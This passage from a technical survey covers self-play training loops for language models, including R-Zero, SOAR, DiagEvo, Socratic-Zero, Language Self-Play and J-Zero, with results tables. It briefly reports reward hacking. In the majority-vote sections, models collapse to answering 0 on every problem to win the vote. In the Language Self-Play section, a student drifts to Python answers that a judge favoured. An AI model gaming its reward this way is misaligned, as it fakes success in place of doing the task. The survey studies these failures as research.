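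Voting still gave the student pseudo-labels that were more reliable than its single attempts. With GPT-4o as the judge, 63% of the third round's pseudo-labels were correct, while no version of the student scored above 50.5% on the same questions.

In the fourth round, the student lost more than it had gained in the second and third. A model with 0.6 billion parameters peaked after the first round. Larger models peaked later but also declined. *R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) also reports that R-Zero usually levels off or declines after three rounds, and in the tests for *J-Zero* (2026) it peaked after two.

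Huang and colleagues doubt that wrong pseudo-labels alone explain the decline. The smallest model began to get worse when 70.6% of its labels were correct, while the 4B model was still improving with 48.8%. They suggest that training only on model-written text also narrows what the models produce. Their comparison shows that no single level of accuracy triggers the decline, but small models may tolerate fewer errors. Repeating the rounds with the same questions and corrected answers would better separate the two explanations.

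Using one model for both roles worsened the results. The single model's mathematics score peaked at 47.31 in the first round and fell to 43.89 by the fourth, and only about a third of its pseudo-labels were correct in the third and fourth rounds. Absolute Zero also uses one model for both roles, but doesn't rely on that model to mark the answers.

### When the wrong answer is the favourite

Consider a question to which the student gives one particular wrong answer 45% of the time and the right answer 40% of the time, with the other 15% scattered over many answers. Taking more votes makes the pseudo-label less likely to be correct:

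| Votes | Wrong answer leads | Right answer leads | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 36% | 13% |
| 100 | 69% | 27% | 4% |
| 1,000 | 96% | 4% | under 1% |

When the student's most common answer to a question is wrong, 10 votes sometimes still pick the right answer by luck, but 1,000 votes almost always pick the wrong one. More votes remove the error due to chance but not the error due to the student's bias. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for questions with two possible answers, the chance of a wrong pseudo-label approaches 1 as the number of votes grows if the student is right less than half the time.

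Training then strengthens the favourite. According to He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, if an answer with probability q wins the vote and the student trains fully on that label, the answer's new probability is

cq / (cq + 1 − q),

where c is a number greater than 1 that depends on how far the training rule lets the student move. Take c = 2. The wrong answer rises from 45% to 62%, then to 77% and 87%, while the right answer falls from 40% to 28%, 17% and 10%. A single training step covers only part of one such move, but the direction is the same. He and colleagues proved that the winner's probability tends to 1 if the same answer keeps winning and every update makes it more likely. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) contains a similar result.

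R-Zero's reward doesn't discourage such questions. An agreement of 0.45 gives the professor a reward of 0.9 out of 1, and the question passes the filter whenever the leading answer has between 3 and 7 of the 10 votes.

The majority answer is wrong much more often as questions get harder, according to *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026). In *Beyond Majority Voting*, Wu, Tan and colleagues similarly found that correct solutions to complex problems are often in the minority.

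### Majority voting on fixed problems

R-Zero's questions and pseudo-labels change together, so it is hard to tell which causes the decline. Other researchers have trained students by majority vote on fixed lists of human-written problems, which removes the professor from the experiment.

*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) found that a student trained on its own majority votes at first improves about as much as one trained on the true answers. With longer training, its accuracy suddenly collapses because it learns to win every vote by giving the same final answer to every question.

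*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives examples from a small Qwen model trained by majority vote on science problems. On a problem about preparing a sugar solution, the model correctly works out that it needs 68.4 grams of sugar, then gives 0 as its final answer. It also answers 0 to a problem about a spinning wheel, after deriving the correct formula. Because every attempt gives 0 as the final answer, 0 becomes the majority answer and all the attempts earn the full reward.

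He and colleagues tested whether better settings could prevent the collapse by varying four settings across five ways of rewarding a model for its own agreement or confidence. The model eventually got worse under nearly every combination. Voting was among the slowest to fail, but even the most stable version collapsed after about 1,000 steps. R-Zero's student declines after about 60 steps, in the fourth round. The comparison is rough because the models and problems differ, but it suggests that something besides voting speeds up R-Zero's decline.

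The outcome depends heavily on the student's initial ability. Wang and colleagues ran majority-vote training on the questions from six tests, without the answers. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct improved on all six, rising from 43.1% to 52.7% on a set of competition problems. The 1.5B version improved on some, but on the mathematics questions of MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test, it fell from 39.5% to 10.9%. On the 2025 AIME, almost all of its pseudo-labels were wrong from the start. Its answers became nearly unanimous during training, and its accuracy fell to zero.

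Shafayat and colleagues found three ways to delay or avoid collapse:

- **Stop early.** Accuracy on different tests peaked at nearly the same step, so a small set of labelled questions was enough to show when to stop.
- **Fix the labels.** Training was stable when the base model voted once at the beginning and the labels never changed.
- **Use easier problems.** A student trained on the easiest third of the problems kept improving over three passes through them. It reached about the level of a student trained on the whole set with true answers.

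R-Zero goes against the last two. Each round, it makes new pseudo-labels with a student that has already trained on earlier mistakes, and its professor looks for harder problems as the student improves. Its filter also removes questions on which more than seven of the ten answers agree, although the majority vote is most likely to be right on those questions.

A model can improve even when it trains on wrong labels. He and colleagues trained a model on six problems, one at a time, where the highest-rewarded answer was mostly wrong. Each time, the model went from wrong to right on two other problems. The experiment rewarded confidence instead of votes and tested the model on only two problems, but it may help explain why R-Zero's student kept improving when about half of its labels were wrong.

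Several later methods add safeguards to majority voting. *RESTRAIN* uses the whole spread of answers instead of relying on a weak majority, and penalises overconfident attempts. TTRL-Guard, described in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), tries to detect when correct answers are disappearing from the vote and to step in before a wrong answer becomes the majority. That survey concludes that such safeguards reduce the problem but still tie the reward to the student's own answers.

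### Questions that only look different

Li and colleagues trace R-Zero's decline partly to repetition. Its penalty for repetition compares only questions in the same batch, so the professor can reuse questions from the previous round without being penalized. The penalty also compares only wording, so it can miss nearly identical exercises in different words, such as a puzzle about counting chickens and rabbits from their legs and one about cars and wheels. During training, the penalty fell from round to round while repetition rose.

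Their system, R-Diverse, stores past questions and mixes some of them into the student's training. A separate model turns each new question into a short program that would solve it, and the software penalises the professor if this program resembles earlier ones. Starting from Qwen3-4B-Base, R-Diverse reached a mathematics average of 50.68 after three rounds and 52.59 after five, compared with R-Zero's 49.07. It still marks answers by majority vote, so part of R-Zero's decline seems to come from the questions rather than the marks.

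### DiagEvo and the student's mistakes

R-Zero's professor receives feedback on whether a question divided the student's answers, but not on why. DiagEvo, which Wei, Ding and colleagues (2026) describe in *Learning What to Practice*, adds a third model, the diagnostician, to find the reason. The diagnostician compares an attempt whose answer matches the pseudo-label with one whose answer doesn't, and looks for the first point where their reasoning differs.

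In one example, the student had to solve log₂(x − 1) + log₂(x − 5) = 3. Both attempts found two candidates, 3 + 2√3 and 3 − 2√3. Only one checked them against the condition that x must be greater than 5, which rules out the second. The diagnostician recorded the mistake in general terms, as a failure to check conditions after doing the algebra.

DiagEvo stores these causes in a memory. In the next round, the professor writes some questions freely and aims others at recorded causes, choosing the most frequent ones more often. The professor writes more of these targeted questions when the memory contains more unresolved failures. Once the student's answers to the questions about a cause reach an average agreement of 70%, DiagEvo marks the cause as mastered and stops targeting it directly, though it may still combine that cause with an unresolved one in a new question.

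The filter also now requires the leading answer to have at least 1.6 times as many votes as the runner-up. A question with a 45% to 40% split fails this test, but one with 60% of the votes for a wrong answer and 20% for the right one would pass.

The next table gives averages on five mathematics tests. This set differs from the seven tests used for R-Zero, so Wei and colleagues reran R-Zero for comparison.

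| Starting model | Before training | R-Zero | DiagEvo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 53.0 | 60.6 | 68.3 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 63.4 | 67.8 | 72.3 |
| OctoThinker-8B | 35.9 | 46.0 | 52.7 |

The diagnostician here was an instruction-tuned 4B model. Replacing it with a 235B model added only about one point, so the gains don't seem to depend on a much stronger model's knowledge. Training the professor mattered more, since freezing it lowered the score by 3.8 points on Qwen3-8B-Base.

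DiagEvo postponed the decline but didn't prevent it. On Qwen3-8B-Base, the average peaked at 72.3 in the fifth round and fell to 71.4 by the seventh. A version without the error memory peaked at 69.5 in the third round and ended at 68.0. DiagEvo also made the pseudo-labels more accurate. On 200 fifth-round questions with human-checked answers, 65% of the labels were correct with neither the memory nor the new filter, 72% with only the memory, and 75% with both.

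The diagnosis still depends on the pseudo-label being right. If it is wrong, the diagnostician treats the correct reasoning as the mistake, and the professor then writes questions to train that reasoning away. Mastery has the same weakness, because a student that consistently makes the same mistake will also reach 70% agreement.

DiagEvo also uses some data from outside the loop. Wei and colleagues used 600 questions with known answers to tune the system and to choose which round's model to keep, which is how they decided to stop at the fifth round.

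## SOAR: a professor paid for its student's progress

*Teaching Models to Teach Themselves* (Sundaram, Quan and colleagues, 2026) describes SOAR (Self-Optimization via Asymmetric RL), a loop in which the professor earns a reward only if practising on its problems makes the student better at a separate set of hard problems. These hard problems are human-written questions with known answers. DiagEvo uses questions of this kind only to tune the system, whereas SOAR uses them to reward the professor.

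SOAR trains copies of the student on the professor's problems and then tests the copies. This directly measures how much the student learns from the problems, whereas a pass rate only measures how difficult they are.

### Problems with no correct attempts

The hard problems came from three collections of competition mathematics. Sundaram and colleagues had Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, attempt each problem 128 times and kept only those it never solved. They used half of these for training and half for testing.

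| Collection | Problems at the start | Hard training problems | Hard test problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 5,000 | 359 | 360 |
| HARP | 4,768 | 714 | 714 |
| OlympiadBench | 674 | 158 | 158 |

A model that fails a problem 128 times out of 128 may still be able to solve it. If it succeeds once in 400 attempts on average, it will fail all 128 about 73% of the time. Given 32 new attempts at each MATH test problem, the untrained model solved 7.5% of the problems at least once. But such successes are too rare for ordinary reinforcement learning to work well. Training directly on the hard problems raised the figure only to 9.6%.

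### One step of the professor's training

The professor (the teacher in the paper) and the student start as copies of the same model, then train separately. The professor's training is the outer loop. Each step contains 16 short training runs for copies of the student, which form the inner loop:

1. The professor writes 256 problems with answers, and the software divides them into four sets of 64. The prompt lists topics such as algebra and geometry but gives no example problems, because the professor often copied examples in early tests. The software rejects replies in the wrong format, but nothing checks whether a question makes sense or its answer is right.
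2. Four copies of the current student train on each set for ten updates, using the professor's answers as the answer key.
3. The 16 copies and the current student all take an exam of 64 problems, drawn from the hard training problems. Each gives one answer per problem, always choosing the most probable next token so that chance plays less of a part.
4. The software calculates how much each copy improved on the current student. The average improvement of the four copies trained on a set is the reward for every problem in that set, and the professor trains to write more problems like those in the better sets.

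Suppose the current student solves 1 of the 64 exam problems, and the four copies trained on one set solve 2, 1, 3 and 2. Their average gain is one problem, so the set's reward is 1/64, or about 0.016. RLOO, a training rule related to GRPO, subtracts the average of the other sets' rewards from each set's reward. If the other three sets get rewards of 0.004, 0 and −0.004, their average is 0, so this set's advantage is 0.016.

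In principle, one could calculate exactly how a small change to the professor's weights would alter the trained student, but this would take a lot of computation because the effect must be traced through each of the student's updates. SOAR avoids this calculation by using only the exam scores.

### Promoting an improved student

The software normally discards all 16 copies after each step and begins the next step with the same student. If the average reward over the last three steps exceeds 0.01, which is less than one extra exam problem out of 64, the software promotes a copy to be the new student. It takes the set with the highest reward and picks the copy with the median gain on that set, to avoid choosing the luckiest one. It also saves the set's 64 problems, which the researchers call promotion questions.

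The professor then has to improve on a better student, so problems that once earned a reward may stop earning one. In one run on HARP, the reward rose between steps 18 and 27 and led to a promotion. It then fell, fluctuated for about 50 steps, and rose again, leading to a second promotion at around step 86. When Sundaram and colleagues switched off promotion, the professor they trained was less useful to new students.

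### What a run costs

A SOAR run used 32 high-end GPUs for 48 to 60 hours, or roughly 1,500 to 1,900 GPU-hours, to train a model with only three billion parameters. Each student update uses 32 attempts at each of eight problems, so a single update of the professor takes about 41,000 student attempts. Those attempts produce only four rewards, one for each set of 64 problems, and the rewards don't show which problems in a set helped.

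### Results against direct training and human-written problems

Sundaram and colleagues tested the promotion questions by training new copies of the original student on both these questions and the hard training problems. The table shows the percentage of hard test problems that the student solved at least once in 32 attempts. No professor trained with OlympiadBench as its exam, so the two SOAR scores in that column come from questions developed for MATH and for HARP.

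| Practice added to the hard training problems | MATH | HARP | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student before any training | 7.5 | 6.4 | 5.8 |
| None (direct training) | 9.6 | 8.2 | 6.9 |
| 128 questions from a professor paid by pass rate | 14.1 | 9.6 | 9.1 |
| SOAR's promotion questions (128 to 256) | 18.9 | 12.3 | 10.6 and 12.0 |
| 128 human-written problems from HARP | 23.0 | 8.7 | 10.6 |
| 128 human-written problems from MATH | 21.8 | 11.9 | 14.6 |
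| 6,750 human-written problems from MATH | 22.0 | 16.2 | 13.1 |

On MATH, SOAR's questions produced about three quarters of the gain that the full set of human problems did, and on HARP they produced about half. On HARP they also did better than 128 human-written problems from the same collection.

The student still fails most of the time. With SOAR, its success rate on a single attempt was 1.7% on MATH and 0.7% on HARP, compared with 0.5% and 0.4% with direct training. However, reinforcement learning can use even rare successes. On MATH, the student practised on invented problems for 64 steps, then switched to the hard ones and kept improving.

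Giving direct training more computing power helped less than SOAR did. With 128 attempts per problem instead of 32, the MATH score reached 12.4%. Sundaram and colleagues conclude that extra computing power can't replace SOAR, but they gave direct training much less of it than SOAR uses. An ordinary student run took about 96 GPU-hours, and even four times that is only about a quarter of a SOAR run.

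### Results against a professor paid by pass rate

For the pass-rate comparison, Sundaram and colleagues kept the same procedure but changed the professor's reward to 1 − p, or 0 if the student never gave the professor's answer. This is nearly the same reward as in Absolute Zero. They trained three professors this way. Some wrote very effective questions, but students who practised on one professor's questions made little or no progress on any of the three collections. The MATH average of 14.1 therefore has a standard deviation of 7.5, against 5.3 for SOAR's 18.9. With so few professors and so much overlap between the scores, the evidence that SOAR is more reliable is stronger than the evidence that it is better on average.

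The professor rewarded by pass rate also had a disadvantage compared with Absolute Zero's. Its pass rate measured how often the student matched the professor's own unconfirmed answers, whereas Absolute Zero gets the answers by running code. The result therefore doesn't show that rewarding progress would work better where a checker is available.

Rewarding professors by pass rate also made their questions much less varied. The researchers measured variety with the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct concepts a collection contains. For 128 questions, the score was 34.9 for the untrained professor, 32.0 and 34.7 for professors trained with SOAR on MATH and HARP, and 10.8 for professors rewarded by pass rate.

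The untrained professor could already write useful questions. Some students who practised on its questions did about as well as those taught by a SOAR professor, but the results varied more. SOAR therefore seems mainly to make good questions more common, much as Chae and colleagues found that Absolute Zero mainly made good solutions more common.

### Useful questions with wrong answers

Sundaram and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to check whether each question was well posed, meaning complete and solvable, and whether the professor's answer was correct.

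| | Untrained professor | Paid by pass rate | Trained with SOAR | Promotion questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well posed | 53.6% | 63.5% | 70.0% | 64.6% |
| Correct answer | 23.2% | 55.5% | 36.5% | 32.8% |
| Distinct concepts (Vendi score) | 34.9 | 10.8 | 32.0 to 34.7 | 28.3 |
| Student's score on MATH | not listed | 14.1 | 19.1 | 18.9 |

Students learned more from the promotion questions than from the pass-rate professor's questions, even though only a third of the promotion questions had correct answers, compared with more than half of the pass-rate professor's. One SOAR question was to find x in x³ − y³ = (2x + 3y)y². The answer provided was 3, but the equation has two unknowns and doesn't determine x.

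Sundaram and colleagues conclude that, for a student at this level, a question's structure and concepts matter more than a correct answer. The exam may also explain why wrong answers did so little harm. If a set of problems teaches the student bad habits, exam scores fall and the professor loses reward. R-Zero has no such correction, so its student can keep training on the same mistake.

The figures support the value of variety more clearly than the value of well-posed questions. The promotion questions were well posed only slightly more often than the pass-rate professor's, but they covered far more concepts. Correct answers may still help, since 128 human-written problems led to higher MATH scores than SOAR's questions did. Correcting the answers to SOAR's questions and training the student again would test this directly.

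How the professor wrote its answers also mattered. When it wrote each question first and the answer in a separate reply, no run had more than one promotion, and average MATH scores stayed between 8.0% and 11.4%.

### Teaching what the professor can't solve

The trained professor had learned to write problems that helped a student, but it did no better than the original model when it attempted the hard MATH test problems itself. Sundaram and colleagues give the example of a model that can't solve a difficult calculus problem but can write easy exercises on the chain rule, a basic technique that the problem requires. The model has seen many such exercises in its original training text, and it learns from the exam scores which kinds to write.

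They extend the idea to the Riemann hypothesis, which was unproved when they wrote. They suggest that the mathematical literature might already contain the pieces of a proof, and that a professor might find the right sequence of smaller results to teach. But SOAR's professor gets no reward until a student does better on the exam. If the exam consisted only of the Riemann hypothesis, every set of practice problems would get no reward until one led to a complete proof, so the exam has to include problems the student can almost solve.

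The published experiments also cover only one small model. In a later talk, *Self-improving at the Frontier of Learnability*, Sundaram mentioned new results showing the same trends in eight-billion-parameter models. She named the amount of computing required as a limitation and subjects outside mathematics and code as an open question.

### The exam is still human

Sundaram and colleagues describe SOAR as a way past a plateau "without additional curated data". It removes the need for people to write practice material, but it still relies on hard problems and answers written by people for the exam that measures the student's progress. In a 200-step run on MATH, the software draws 12,800 exam problems from a pool of 359, so it uses each human answer about 36 times. The final student also trains on those problems directly.

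This still saves work, because people don't have to guess which easier problems would lead up to the hard ones, and they can reuse the exam. However, someone has to know the exam's answers. Once a model can solve every problem that people can answer, the exam can no longer measure progress. In formal mathematics, people might need to supply only the statements, because Lean can check a proof of a theorem that nobody has proved before.

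Hiding the test questions from the professor also prevents it from raising the student's score by giving away the answers. *The Assistance Dilemma* (2026), which trains models to tutor in conversation, found that a reward for learning can favour either teaching the student or just giving the answer, depending on how learning is measured. *Sherpa* (2026) also rewards a tutor for the student's improvement during a dialogue. In *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling* (2025), the professor receives the solution and is rewarded for explaining it in a way the student can follow. Unlike these tutors, which explain existing problems, SOAR's professor has to invent new ones.

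### Cheaper ways to use hard problems

*CompassPlay*, whose theorem-proving version compares directions of training, also has a version for code that estimates progress without training any copies of the student. It starts from human-written solutions to 32 MATH problems. Let g be the gradient of the student's error on a new problem, meaning the direction in which a change to its weights would increase the error fastest, and let h be the gradient for the 32 human solutions. A small training step of size η on the new problem reduces the error on the human solutions by approximately

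η (g · h).

When the two gradients point in similar directions, their product is positive, and practice on the new problem should also help with the human ones. A larger g would increase the product even if its direction were no better, so the professor's reward uses only the angle between the gradients.

Average coding accuracy was 58.4% with this reward in Absolute Zero's loop, compared with 56.9% with the original reward. Mathematics accuracy was 50.4%, compared with 47.7%, but this gain is uncertain because results varied across the three runs of each method. The paper describes mathematics as outside the training domain because the student practised only on code, but human mathematics solutions guided the choice of practice tasks.

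A 200-step run took 95 GPU-hours. The researchers also built their own version of SOAR, which took 109 GPU-hours for 20 steps and scored lower. They ran it only once, and for a tenth as many steps, so this is better evidence about how much compute SOAR needs than about how well it teaches.

*GASP* (Jana, Sancaktar and colleagues, 2026) points out that SOAR's reward can be sparse or noisy when the exam is very hard. In GASP, the professor sees a hard problem and writes an easier version, which the software keeps if the student solves it 30% to 70% of the time. The professor then writes a harder version of the easier problem without seeing the original again, so that it can't copy the original. The professor's reward depends on the student's pass rate, so the software doesn't have to train extra students to calculate it.

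In GASP, Jana and colleagues used 146 programming problems that their model had failed to solve even after ordinary reinforcement learning. Compared with Absolute Zero's unguided professor, GASP raised the share of separate test problems solved within 20 attempts by 2.5%. It also solved some of the 146 that no comparison method could. Overall, it performed about as well as training on human-written problems, which again guided the professor.

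### When the professor is a stronger model

SOAR's professor starts with the same abilities as its student. Many other systems use a much stronger model as the professor, which allows larger gains but makes them harder to interpret.

*Socratic-Zero* (Wang, Jiao et al., 2025) uses a fixed professor with 235 billion parameters to teach a student with eight billion. The student attempts each problem eight times, and the professor marks the answers. When an answer is wrong, the professor writes a new problem aimed at that mistake, with a full solution. Training makes the student's correct attempts more likely and its wrong ones less likely. If every attempt fails, the student learns from the professor's solution instead.

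The system begins with 100 human-written questions, and the student first trains on solutions to 1,500 hard problems, although the paper's subtitle calls the system "data-free". With this preparation, the student scored 28.0% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 12.0% without it. The table gives averages over seven mathematics tests.

| Training of Qwen3-8B-Base | Average |
|---|---|
| None | 29.9% |
| Preparation on 1,500 problems | 35.9% |
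| Preparation and a fixed set of invented problems | 40.7% |
| Preparation and three rounds of Socratic-Zero | 56.1% |

The abstract reports a gain of 20.2 points over earlier ways of generating data, but in the results table that is the gain over the prepared student. The gain over fixed invented problems is 15.4 points. That is still large, but a far more capable model chose the student's problems, marked its work and showed it solutions.

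The professor's ability can make a large difference to the student's progress. *X-Coder* (2026) compared two sources of 32,000 programming tasks and solutions, using the same student and training method. The student's score on a coding test rose by 10.2 points with material from an open model and by 18.4 points with material from stronger proprietary models.

In *Compete then Collaborate*, Kim (2026) tested Claude, OpenAI's Codex, Grok and Gemini as professors for Qwen2.5-Coder. The professors wrote solutions to competition problems from an existing collection rather than setting their own, and the software ran tests to check the solutions. Gemini solved 77% of 150 hard problems, Claude and Codex 69% each, and Grok 50%, although many calls to Grok returned no usable code.

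Kim then trained the student to imitate verified solutions from Claude, Codex and Grok, and its score on 68 separate competition problems fell from four correct to two. Reinforcement learning, using tests to check the student's answers, instead raised the score to six at its best and five at the end. A gain of one or two problems out of 68 could easily be chance. Kim credits the improvement to the professors' joint work in building a set of verifiable problems, but this training rewarded the student for passing existing tests and didn't use the professors' solutions as examples, so the result is weak evidence for what the four models can teach.

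Like distillation, these systems can produce better small models but can't by themselves show how to improve the strongest model, which has no stronger professor to learn from. In Socratic-Zero, the professor's marks would also become unreliable once the student could solve problems the professor couldn't. A checker could still mark such a student correctly, but then the new information would come from the checker.

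Socratic-Zero includes one small case of a learner overtaking its professor at writing problems. Wang and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model to imitate how the professor wrote problems, favouring those that the student solved about half the time. Another model scored 37.7% after training on the imitator's problems and 37.1% after training on the professor's. The difference is only 0.6 points, and the researchers still relied on the larger professor to decide which of the imitator's problems were solvable.

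## Loops with a model as judge

SOAR's exam works because its problems have known answers. A resignation letter, a family's itinerary for a week in Paris or a plan for a research project has no known answer, and neither a program nor a majority vote can separate good ones from bad. For a student to practise this kind of work without a person marking every attempt, a model has to judge the attempts.

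### Recognising good work and producing it

It isn't obvious that a student can learn anything from the marks of a judge no more capable than itself. The usual argument that it can is that recognising good work can be easier than producing it. *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) illustrates this by treating a chain of reasoning as a path from the premises to a conclusion. The student has to find a path among many possible ones, while the judge only has to check the steps of one.

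Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, distinguish this computational advantage from a factual one and an aesthetic one. For example, people often recognise a name they can't recall, and a reader can see that Shakespeare's prose is brilliant without being able to write it. Judging essays and advice relies heavily on the aesthetic advantage, which is also the hardest to test because nobody can measure the quality of an essay objectively.

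The judge's advantage applies to judging finished work. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) points out that writing the marking standard is itself a production task, and that a model listing the acceptable answers can leave some out without any sign that they are missing. A judge that has to write its own standard therefore loses part of its advantage.

### The generation-verification gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, turned the argument into a measurement. A model writes many answers to each question, a judge scores them, and the software keeps the ones with high scores. The generation-verification gap is the accuracy of the answers it keeps minus the accuracy of all the answers:

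gap(f, g) = J(f[w(g)]) − J(f).

Here f is the model that writes the answers, g is the judge, J is true accuracy, and f[w(g)] stands for f's answers after filtering by g's scores.

Suppose a student answers a question 100 times and is right 40 times. The judge accepts 30 of the right answers and 20 of the 60 wrong ones. Of the 50 accepted answers, 60% are right, compared with 40% of all the answers, so the gap is 20 percentage points. A judge that accepted half of the right answers and half of the wrong ones would leave the accuracy at 40%, for a gap of zero. If the student learns to imitate the accepted answers perfectly, its accuracy rises by the size of the gap, so the gap measures how much one round of self-training can improve the student.

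Song and colleagues measured the gap in base models from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families. On mathematics questions, the smallest models had no gap under nearly every method of judging, so they could not improve themselves. For larger models, the researchers also measured the gap as a share of the room left for improvement. With some methods, such as having the judge explain its reasoning before scoring, this share grew steadily with the compute used to train the base model. The gap also grew when a stronger model did the judging, and shrank when a stronger model wrote the answers, because its mistakes were harder to spot.

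The next table shows two tasks where the gap mostly vanishes. The models are versions of Qwen-2.

| Task | Model size | Accuracy of all answers | Largest gap reported, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia questions | 7B | 29.1% | 0.8 |
| Trivia questions | 72B | 41.5% | 0.3 |
| 4 by 4 Sudoku | 7B | 2.1% | −0.1 |
| 4 by 4 Sudoku | 72B | 8.8% | 17.0 |

The benefit of these loops depends on how well the particular judge can check the work, rather than on how easy checking is in principle. In trivia, a model that never learned a fact can neither state it nor recognise it. The Sudoku result is more surprising, because a program can easily check a finished grid, yet only the largest models could do it well enough to benefit.

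The gap also shrank during repeated self-training on grade-school mathematics, falling almost to zero within two or three rounds, whatever the size of the model. The trained models did better with a few attempts per question but worse with many, perhaps because the judge had rejected rare correct answers.

Davidson and colleagues qualify the trivia result. They taught eight models invented facts, such as the cure for an imaginary disease, and tested the models throughout training. The models learned to tell true statements from false ones before they could produce the facts. This gap usually closed as the models saw the facts more often, so it may exist mainly for facts a model has only partly learned. However, the researchers supplied the false statements in these tests. A judge in a training loop has to catch the model's own mistakes, as in Song and colleagues' work, and the model already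 treats those mistakes as plausible.

Davidson and colleagues also found a problem with using models as judges in subjects where the correct answers change. After they retrained models on a new answer to an old question, the models gave the new answer but accepted both the old and new answers as correct.

### Self-rewarding models and Language Self-Play

*Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan and colleagues, 2024) used one model as both student and judge. The model wrote several replies to each request and scored them, and was then trained to prefer the highest-scoring reply over the lowest-scoring one. The requests were derived from an initial set that came from outside the loop. Because the judge labels the training examples, this method can reinforce the judge's existing biases.

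*Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (Kuba, Gu and colleagues, 2025) added a professor. In Meta's system, one model writes requests as the professor and answers them as the student. The judge is a reward model, a language model trained to output a score instead of text. The student's reward is the judge's score, and the professor's reward is the negative of the student's average score on that request.

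The professor therefore gains exactly what the student loses, as in the setup that produced unsolvable mazes. After 500 rounds, one of the professor's requests was about how Montessori classrooms differ from traditional ones. One after 1,000 rounds was for a submarine that could dive to 100 metres using a 12-litre scuba tank, and one after 1,500 was for a new programming language in under 1,000 characters. Training penalises the model for moving too far from its original behaviour. This keeps the requests readable, but they may still be impossible to fulfil.

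The student's answer to the submarine request gave the pressure at a depth of 100 metres as about 1,000 times the pressure at sea level, when it is actually about 11 times. A judge can detect such a mistake only if it has learned the relevant physics.

In some early experiments, the student learned to answer most requests in Python because one reward model gave high scores to replies written that way. Kuba and colleagues responded by adding a second score. A frozen copy of the original model marks each exchange out of seven, with points for a clear request, a complete answer and a style the user would probably like. Both the professor and the student receive this score, so the professor is now rewarded for writing sensible requests.

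The table shows how often GPT-4o preferred each trained version's answers to those of the original Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on AlpacaEval, a collection of user requests. An unchanged model would win a third of the time, because ties count separately.

| Training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| GRPO on existing requests | 40.9% |
| Self-play without the second score | 40.1% |
| Self-play with the second score | 40.6% |
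| GRPO, then self-play without the second score | 40.0% |
| GRPO, then self-play with the second score | 43.1% |

Self-play with no supplied requests nearly matched ordinary training, and running it after ordinary training added 2.2 points. On Vicuna, a set of conversational requests, the last version won 46.3% of the time, up from 28.7% before self-play, but it got worse on Koala, which contains typical chatbot questions. Kuba and colleagues acknowledge that the quality of the judge limits how far the student can improve.

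### J-Zero trains the judge too

*J-Zero* tries to raise that limit by training the judge alongside the other two. The professor and student start as separate copies of one base model, and the judge starts as an existing reward model with eight billion parameters. Each round has three stages:

1. The professor trains for five steps. Its instructions ask for challenging requests that a real user might make, mostly for writing, explanations, advice and plans. Its reward is 1 minus the average score of the student's answers, on a scale from 0 to 1, and minus a penalty for repetition.
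2. The professor writes a larger pool of requests, and the software keeps those where the judge's scores for the student's answers vary most. The student trains on these for 15 steps with GRPO, using the judge's scores as its reward.
3. The judge trains for eight steps on pairs of answers, each with a label for the better one.

The second-stage selection extends the learnability reward to marks that aren't simply right or wrong. It tends to remove impossible requests, where every answer is poor, but the professor still earns a high reward for writing them.

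In the third stage, the software labels pairs of answers according to how each answer was produced, not by the judge's own scores. Half the pairs contain the student's and the professor's answers to the same request. The software labels the student's as better because the student has practised answering, while the professor has practised only asking. For the other half, the professor splits a request into three to five smaller tasks, the student does each one, and the professor combines the results. The software labels this combined answer as better than the student's single-attempt answer. These pairs are meant to teach the judge to recognise work slightly beyond what the student can normally do.

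If the judge gives two answers raw scores s₁ and s₂, the probability it assigns to the first being better is

1 / (1 + e^−(s₁ − s₂)).

Scores of 2 and 1, for example, give 73%. If the label favours the first answer, training widens the difference between the scores.

The judge stays reliable only if the labels are usually right. To check the labels, Claude Opus 4.8 compared the answers. It preferred the student's answer to the professor's 87.9% of the time in the first round, but this fell to about 66% as the requests got harder. The combined answers won only 21.1% of their comparisons in the first round. They first won more than half in the fourth round, and later won 70% to 80%. The two kinds of pair are equally common, so by Claude's judgement only about 55% of all labels were right in the first round.

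The next table compares J-Zero with R-Zero. The checkable tests cover mathematics, general reasoning and following precise instructions. The open-ended tests cover writing and general requests, and other language models judge the answers.

| Starting model | Tests | Before training | R-Zero | J-Zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | checkable | 44.9 | 49.6 | 54.4 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | open-ended | 9.6 | 12.7 | 20.8 |
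| Qwen3-8B-Base | checkable | 50.7 | 55.0 | 58.6 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | open-ended | 13.2 | 15.5 | 23.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | checkable | 44.1 | 44.9 | 46.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | open-ended | 17.0 | 17.1 | 17.3 |

The Qwen models gained on mathematics even though most of the requests were unrelated to it. About two thirds of the 4B model's gain on open-ended tests came from one test, AlpacaEval, where its score rose from 6.2 to 28.6. As with SPIRAL's games, the base models gained much more than the Llama model, which had already learned to follow instructions.

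The comparison with R-Zero also gives J-Zero an advantage, because J-Zero's judge had learned from preference data before the loop began. "Zero data" here means that nobody supplied requests or answers during the loop. A fairer way to test the effect of training the judge is to freeze it, as J-Zero does with the 4B model.

| Version | Checkable | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 44.9 | 9.6 |
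| Frozen judge | 52.7 | 16.4 |
| No split-task pairs | 53.2 | 18.7 |
| No student-against-professor pairs | 53.7 | 19.6 |
| Full J-Zero | 54.4 | 20.8 |

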